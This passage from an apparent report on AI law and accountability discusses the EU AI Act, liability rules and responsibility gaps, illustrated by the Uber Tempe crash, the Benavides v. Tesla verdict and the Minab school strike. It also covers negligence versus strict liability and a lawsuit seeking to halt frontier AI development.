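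They also say that law rewards paperwork, and the self-assessment of hiring tools consists largely of checking documents. A company with good lawyers and mediocre software may find this easier than one with better software and weaker lawyers. However, some of the paperwork makes engineers adopt useful practices. A supplier that has to record its pass mark before a test can't change it afterwards, and a regulator needs a record of which software version was in use to investigate a failure.

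Critics' most serious objection is that regulators can't enforce a requirement nobody can measure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines Article 15 in light of machine-learning research and identifies practical challenges that standards and benchmarks will have to address. If regulators adopt a benchmark that mostly tracks general ability, as Ren and colleagues found many safety tests do, a supplier could meet the standard just by buying a larger model. Where measurement is poor, lawmakers can still ban a use, require human review or limit how many people a system affects, but these measures are cruder.

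Defenders of legal regulation answer that without it, the seller decides how much risk other people must bear. If a bus company uses AI to screen 400 applicants for a few jobs, wrongly rejecting a qualified woman costs the company and its AI supplier almost nothing, but she loses a chance of work. Both companies could employ excellent engineers and still tolerate too many of these mistakes. A law can make the mistakes expensive, so that competitors can't gain an advantage by ignoring them.

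That argument is sound as an account of what law could do, but it describes these laws less well. Aviation regulators gave manufacturers a figure for the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure. Under the AI Act, the code of practice and SB 53, the company makes the first judgement of acceptable risk. The laws require it to make that judgement explicitly and, in Europe, to defend it to an authority that can disagree. A seller that must write down how many wrongful rejections it accepts may well choose a lower number than one that never has to think about it.

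### Robustness as one duty among several

According to the omnibus, the high-risk rules address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. A supplier can't make up for failing one requirement by exceeding another. A supplier of extremely robust hiring software still breaks the law if it keeps no documents and gives recruiters no way to override a decision.

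The Act also treats robustness differently depending on what a system is for. The ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers every product intended for that purpose, regardless of how well it works or what safeguards it has. A general image generator falls under the ban only if users could foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, so the strength of those safeguards can decide whether the product is legal.

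European law largely treats robustness and safety as necessary for high-risk systems, but not as enough to make AI responsible. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't treat them even as necessary, since they mainly require developers to disclose and follow their own safety plans.

The AI Act is evidence of what legislators thought worth requiring, and they had reasons unrelated to the meaning of "responsible". The Act also aims to let products move freely between EU countries, and lobbying, compromise and missed deadlines all shaped its text. A statute can't settle what a concept means. Someone who believes that technical robustness and safety make AI responsible could consistently say that the Act is mistaken, or that its other requirements serve other goals.

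The Act places no duties on the software itself. The supplier must make the system robust, and the bus company must oversee it. This fits the view that responsibility belongs to people and organisations, although a legislator who wanted only safe products would also have to address the rules to someone who can obey them.

Obeying the law is also not the same as acting responsibly. A supplier that tests its hiring software for bias in 2026, before the Act requires it, is doing more than its legal duty. Another supplier might rush an untested product onto the market in November 2027 to qualify for the grace period. That could be legal, but most of the applicants the software rejected would not consider it responsible.

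## How people are held to account after harm

When a delivery robot hits a cyclist, someone other than the robot has to pay for her broken wrist and explain why the robot didn't stop.

Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor that must explain itself and a forum that can judge it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw four questions from this definition in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

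| Question | Possible answers in the cyclist's case |
|---|---|
| Who is accountable? | The engineer who trained the camera software, the company that runs the robot, or an executive who did nothing wrong but can explain and pay |
| For what? | The broken wrist, and perhaps harms that courts don't yet recognise |
| To whom? | The cyclist, a lawyer or campaign group acting for her, a regulator, a journalist |
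| Under which circumstances? | After any collision or only after an injury, with a duty to explain, to pay, or both |

Bovens's definition describes these roles but not who should fill them. To decide that, Cooper and colleagues turn to moral philosophy, in which people are to blame for a harm if their faulty actions caused it. Those to blame should almost always have to answer for the harm, and those they hurt should almost always be able to demand an explanation. Openness alone is not enough, because a company that publishes its robot's logs still doesn't have to answer the cyclist's questions about them.

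### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm done with computers. Machine learning has since changed all four.

Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability "many hands". So many people build a computer system that it is hard to find whose mistake caused the harm, and that person may not have made the important decisions. Machine learning adds more people. The robot's supplier might start from a model that a large technology company trained for general use, adjust it with photographs that a contractor labelled, and sell the robot to a delivery firm that chooses the streets. If the robot is bad at recognising cyclists, the fault could lie with any of them. The technology company may not have said what its model was unsuitable for, and the supplier may not have asked. Cooper and colleagues think engineers can learn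 to trace harm through these stages, but a cyclist can't do this on her own.

Another barrier to accountability is the habit of calling errors "bugs", which programmers used to present as a natural hazard of software that was nobody's fault. Better tools have made some of these errors look careless, but machine learning has made the excuse more believable for other errors. A model that learns from examples will always make some mistakes, and engineers distrust one that makes none on its training data because it has probably memorised the examples.

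People also use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet in a shooting. This is easier when developers call their product intelligent. They can also blame chance, because a model's behaviour can depend on details such as the order of its training examples. In one experiment that Cooper and colleagues cite, changing this order noticeably altered how well a model detected tumours. But a developer who knows this can train the model several times and compare the results, so the randomness doesn't excuse a failure to check.

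The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products, but their licences disclaim responsibility for what the products do. AI companies have gone further by citing trade secrets to keep out independent auditors. Some also blame users for misusing products with misleading names or instructions, and Cooper and colleagues give Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

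These barriers can be overcome. For example, many computer scientists came to expect developers to look for unfair discrimination and correct it, rather than accept it as an unavoidable feature of learning from biased data. That expectation made such discrimination harder to excuse.

### What a stated error rate does

Cooper and colleagues argue that robustness work helps accountability in an often overlooked way. To test whether a model behaves as expected in unusual or hostile conditions, developers have to state what they expect. If the supplier has written that the robot fails to stop for a person less than once in 100,000 encounters, and the logs show one failure in 5,000, the supplier can't plausibly call the collision bad luck.

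Developers can also use the same figure as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Out of 1,000 patients, about 60 will get a wrong result, and the developer can tell each of them that the model is performing as promised. That answer treats the 6% error rate as unavoidable, although people decided that 94% was good enough to launch. If a patient rejects it, the developer can then call her result a bug instead.

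A robustness figure helps a forum only if someone has also decided what happens to the people harmed when the system fails. Test results don't oblige the supplier to compensate anyone its robot hits, but it could promise in advance to do so, including in the one encounter in 100,000 that it expects to go wrong.

### When nobody seems to be at fault

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could control it and knew enough about what it would do. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so neither has the control that responsibility requires, and blaming them would be unjust. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines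 or accept these harms.

One reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without predicting each instance. Mara knows that dogs chase squirrels, even though she can't know which squirrel a dog will chase. A company that puts robots on pavements likewise knows that some of them will eventually fail to recognise someone, and it chose to run them anyway. Sven Nyholm (2018) adds in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that people set the goals of such machines, supervise them and can switch them off. He therefore sees the machines' work as closer to a collaboration under human direction than to independent action.

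Other philosophers accept that there are gaps but disagree about how much they matter. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds: there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no official who must answer to the public, and nobody who feels a duty to prevent harm. Better records may help explain a harm without identifying anyone to blame. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher (2022) even welcomes some gaps. When every option is terrible, as when a hospital has too few ventilators, leaving the choice to a machine could spare a doctor blame that nobody deserves. The danger is that the hospital's managers may also escape questions about why there were too few ventilators.

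The reply about foreseeable harm works for most systems now in use, because their developers know the systems fail and often know roughly how frequently. It works less well when a team has tested carefully, fixed everything it found, and then encounters a failure that no reasonable person would have looked for.

Better engineering raises the share of injuries that happen without anyone being careless. Suppose robots injure 100 people a year, 80 because someone was careless and 20 despite proper care. Engineers then prevent 70 of the careless injuries and five of the others. Only 25 people a year now get hurt, but 15 of them have no one to blame, so that share has risen from 20% to 60%.

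Engineering also makes fault easier to find. If a robot records its camera footage, how its software labelled what it showed, and when the brakes were applied, investigators have evidence that a human driver's memory could not provide.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failure, even though they may have had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

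### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed her. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

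| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognised that she was in the car's path and began a one-second pause |
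| 0.2 | Ended the pause, sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

The system had detected her in good time but never identified her as crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement.

Several of the other failures resulted from people's decisions. Uber's engineers added the pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system gave the operator no warning. The engineers also limited how hard the car could brake. When the pause began, the car was about 23 metres from Herzberg and needed at least 27 metres to stop within that limit. Because the car could no longer avoid her, the design ruled out emergency braking, even though it would have reduced the speed of impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. Volvo later ran 20 simulations with that braking switched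 on, and the car avoided the crash in 17 of them.

All this left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one and rarely reviewed the videos that showed what they were doing.

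Bovens's questions have a different answer in each forum that dealt with the crash.

| Forum | Who answered, and for what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal investigators | Uber, the operator and Arizona's transport department, for their parts in the crash | Findings and safety recommendations, but no penalty |
| Arizona prosecutors | The operator, for endangering Herzberg | Three years of supervised probation |
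| Herzberg's family | Uber, for her death | A settlement |

Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). The NTSB adopted its report eight months later. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. According to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*, Uber reportedly settled with the family shortly after the crash, so no civil court examined its decisions in public.

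The NTSB learned more than any other forum but had the least power to punish anyone. It does not assign blame, and federal law bars lawyers from using its reports in suits for damages. These limits have a purpose, since engineers may speak more freely to investigators who can't penalize them. But a family that sues has to gather much of the evidence again.

Elish's idea fits this case in part. The operator was the only person a court punished, although the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (Engadget, *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality*, 2019). A critique on Visual Expert's website objects that even the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. She also bore some responsibility because watching the road was her job, she could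 have done it, and she knew why it mattered.

The crash is also a poor example of a responsibility gap. Uber knew that its system was experimental and would fail, and people in safety management had known about automation complacency for decades. Many people could have foreseen the harm, so the difficulty was deciding how to divide responsibility among them.

### A jury divides the blame

A Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and struck a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

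Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and admitted taking his eyes off the road. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury valued the couple's losses at $129 million, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant and deter others.

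The percentages offer a practical way round the barrier of many hands, because the jurors could hold responsible both a careless driver and the company whose product let him be careless. Getting the evidence was harder. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from the seconds before the crash. Their own expert recovered the data, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. The parties also dispute the amount. Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million ($43 million in compensation and $129 million in punitive damages). According to Michigan Public (2025), the plaintiffs say the limit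 is three times all the compensation. That would be $387 million, so the $200 million punitive award would stand.

Other outsiders have backed Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a company shouldn't be punished when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. That doesn't follow, because one party's worse conduct doesn't excuse the other's. But the group also denies that Tesla's conduct was reprehensible at all, and the judges could agree. Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

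The Chamber objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to fit features that are not standard in the industry. This is a reasonable worry, because a manufacturer can't easily obey a rule that a jury invents after the crash. However, if following the industry's habits were always enough, the industry would set its own legal standard. The American judge Learned Hand rejected that idea in 1932, in a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

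### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

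The American military struck more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that uses AI to combine intelligence and plan strikes. The system grew out of Project Maven, which Google left after its employees protested.

Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The site had once belonged to a military base. A Chinese summary of American press reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), says that commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

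The role of AI is in dispute. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. However, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-preparation software did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people and old data. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target.

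Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Both could be true, but a human decision is a weak safeguard if the person has no time to think. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review what the software proposes.

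If CNN's sources are right, the software worked as it should have and people overrode it. The account of staff who trusted Maven to find stale data points to a different failure, in which nobody had made clear whether that was the software's job. Outsiders can't tell which failure occurred, or whether both did, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reports, and an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers. According to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), press accounts of the review add that the military had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The findings were still secret as of 26 November, O'Connor writes.

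In Bovens's terms, there are many possible actors, but no forum has been able to make them answer. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school had been hit, but four months later the administration had not directly accepted blame. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* records that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. A United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but it can't punish anyone. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants an investigation into whether those responsible should have known about the school, and prosecution of anyone guilty of a war crime. Even proof of carelessness might not lead to a conviction, since war crimes usually require intent or at least recklessness. The families have little hope in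 American courts, because the law that lets people sue the US government excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

Central Command has nevertheless tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder describes a proposal for a simple check that would automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Such changes may well prevent another Minab, and they show that an organisation can learn from a mistake without publicly admitting one. But changing procedures is no explanation to the families of why their children died, and outsiders still can't judge whether the military has fixed the right problem.

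### Negligence and strict liability

In civil law, much depends on whether an injured person has to prove that somebody was careless. Under negligence, she does. Learned Hand put the test into algebra in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

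Suppose a delivery firm's robots hit ten people a year, causing each person $50,000 of harm. Better sensors would cost $200,000 a year and prevent six of the collisions. Because that would avoid $300,000 of harm, more than the sensors cost, a firm that doesn't fit them is negligent and has to pay. If it does fit them, it has taken reasonable care, and the four people its robots still hit get no compensation.

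Under strict liability, the firm pays those four as well, a total of $200,000 a year. It will still buy the sensors, because they save more than they cost, but it must also consider whether the robots are worth running. If they earn only $150,000 a year after other costs, the firm will take them off the streets. Under negligence, it would keep them running and leave the victims with the losses. Steven Shavell set out this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

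Strict liability therefore suits cases where a careful developer's system fails, because it compensates the victim without finding anyone at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour it for harms to which many people contributed, because it shifts the burden of bad luck from the victim to those best able to prevent the harm and gives them a reason to take extraordinary care.

The main objection to strict liability is that it can slow down products that would make people safer. Suppose self-driving cars cause half as many injuries as human drivers. If their makers must pay for every injury while human drivers pay only when they are careless, self-driving cars will carry an extra cost despite being safer. Legislators could fix this by holding human drivers strictly liable too. Strict liability also leaves out part of accountability, because a firm that pays promptly, or whose insurer pays for it,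 may never have to explain why its robot hit the cyclist.

### New European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. The cyclist has to prove that the robot was defective, that she was hurt, and that the defect caused the injury. She doesn't have to prove that the robot's maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

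This weakens several of Nissenbaum's barriers. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It will also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, so a breach of the AI Act's robustness duty could help the cyclist win. If the technology's complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The manufacturer can't avoid these rules through its licence terms, and it remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce.

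The law still leaves a gap in liability when a developer has been careful. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries can limit this defence. If a court accepts the defence, the cyclist bears the loss from a failure that nobody could have foreseen, which is the case that worried Matthias.

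The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A woman can't use it if hiring software wrongly rejects her for a job as a bus driver. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped people like her. She would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed in some cases that the fault had led to the system's decision. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Applicants can still rely on laws against discrimination, which shift the burden of proof to the company once an applicant produces facts that suggest unequal treatment, but often the company holds those facts.

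### Harm that no court can undo

Critics object that accountability always comes too late. The verdict in the Benavides case came more than six years after the crash, and money could not undo her death.

The usual reply is that people behave differently when they expect to answer for what they do. The delivery firm buys sensors to prevent collisions because it expects to pay for any that happen. On this view, a court also affects thousands of decisions that never lead to a case.

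Liability is a weaker deterrent for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the firm can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and liability alone gives it almost no reason to spend more than that. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes requiring developers to buy insurance. He also proposes awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk while courts can still enforce payment.

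Evidence that liability makes people more careful is mixed. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of American medicine, most of which found no link between greater legal risk and better results for patients. Doctors are usually insured, and many injured patients never sue. An AI company that faced a $243 million verdict in its own name might react more strongly, but that is a guess. In O'Connor's article, Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, points to a more basic problem. Organisations that never check the effects of their AI can't learn from their mistakes, whatever penalties they face.

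Some campaigners have gone to court to prevent harm before it occurs. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from company leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

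A court can order a company to stop doing something before anyone has died from it, so the objection about timing does not apply to the suit. But private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must generally show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear has not happened yet. A judge would also have to decide how dangerous unreleased models are, and the companies' own staff disagree about that. And if executives' public warnings help to win the case, other executives will have a good reason to stop warning the public.
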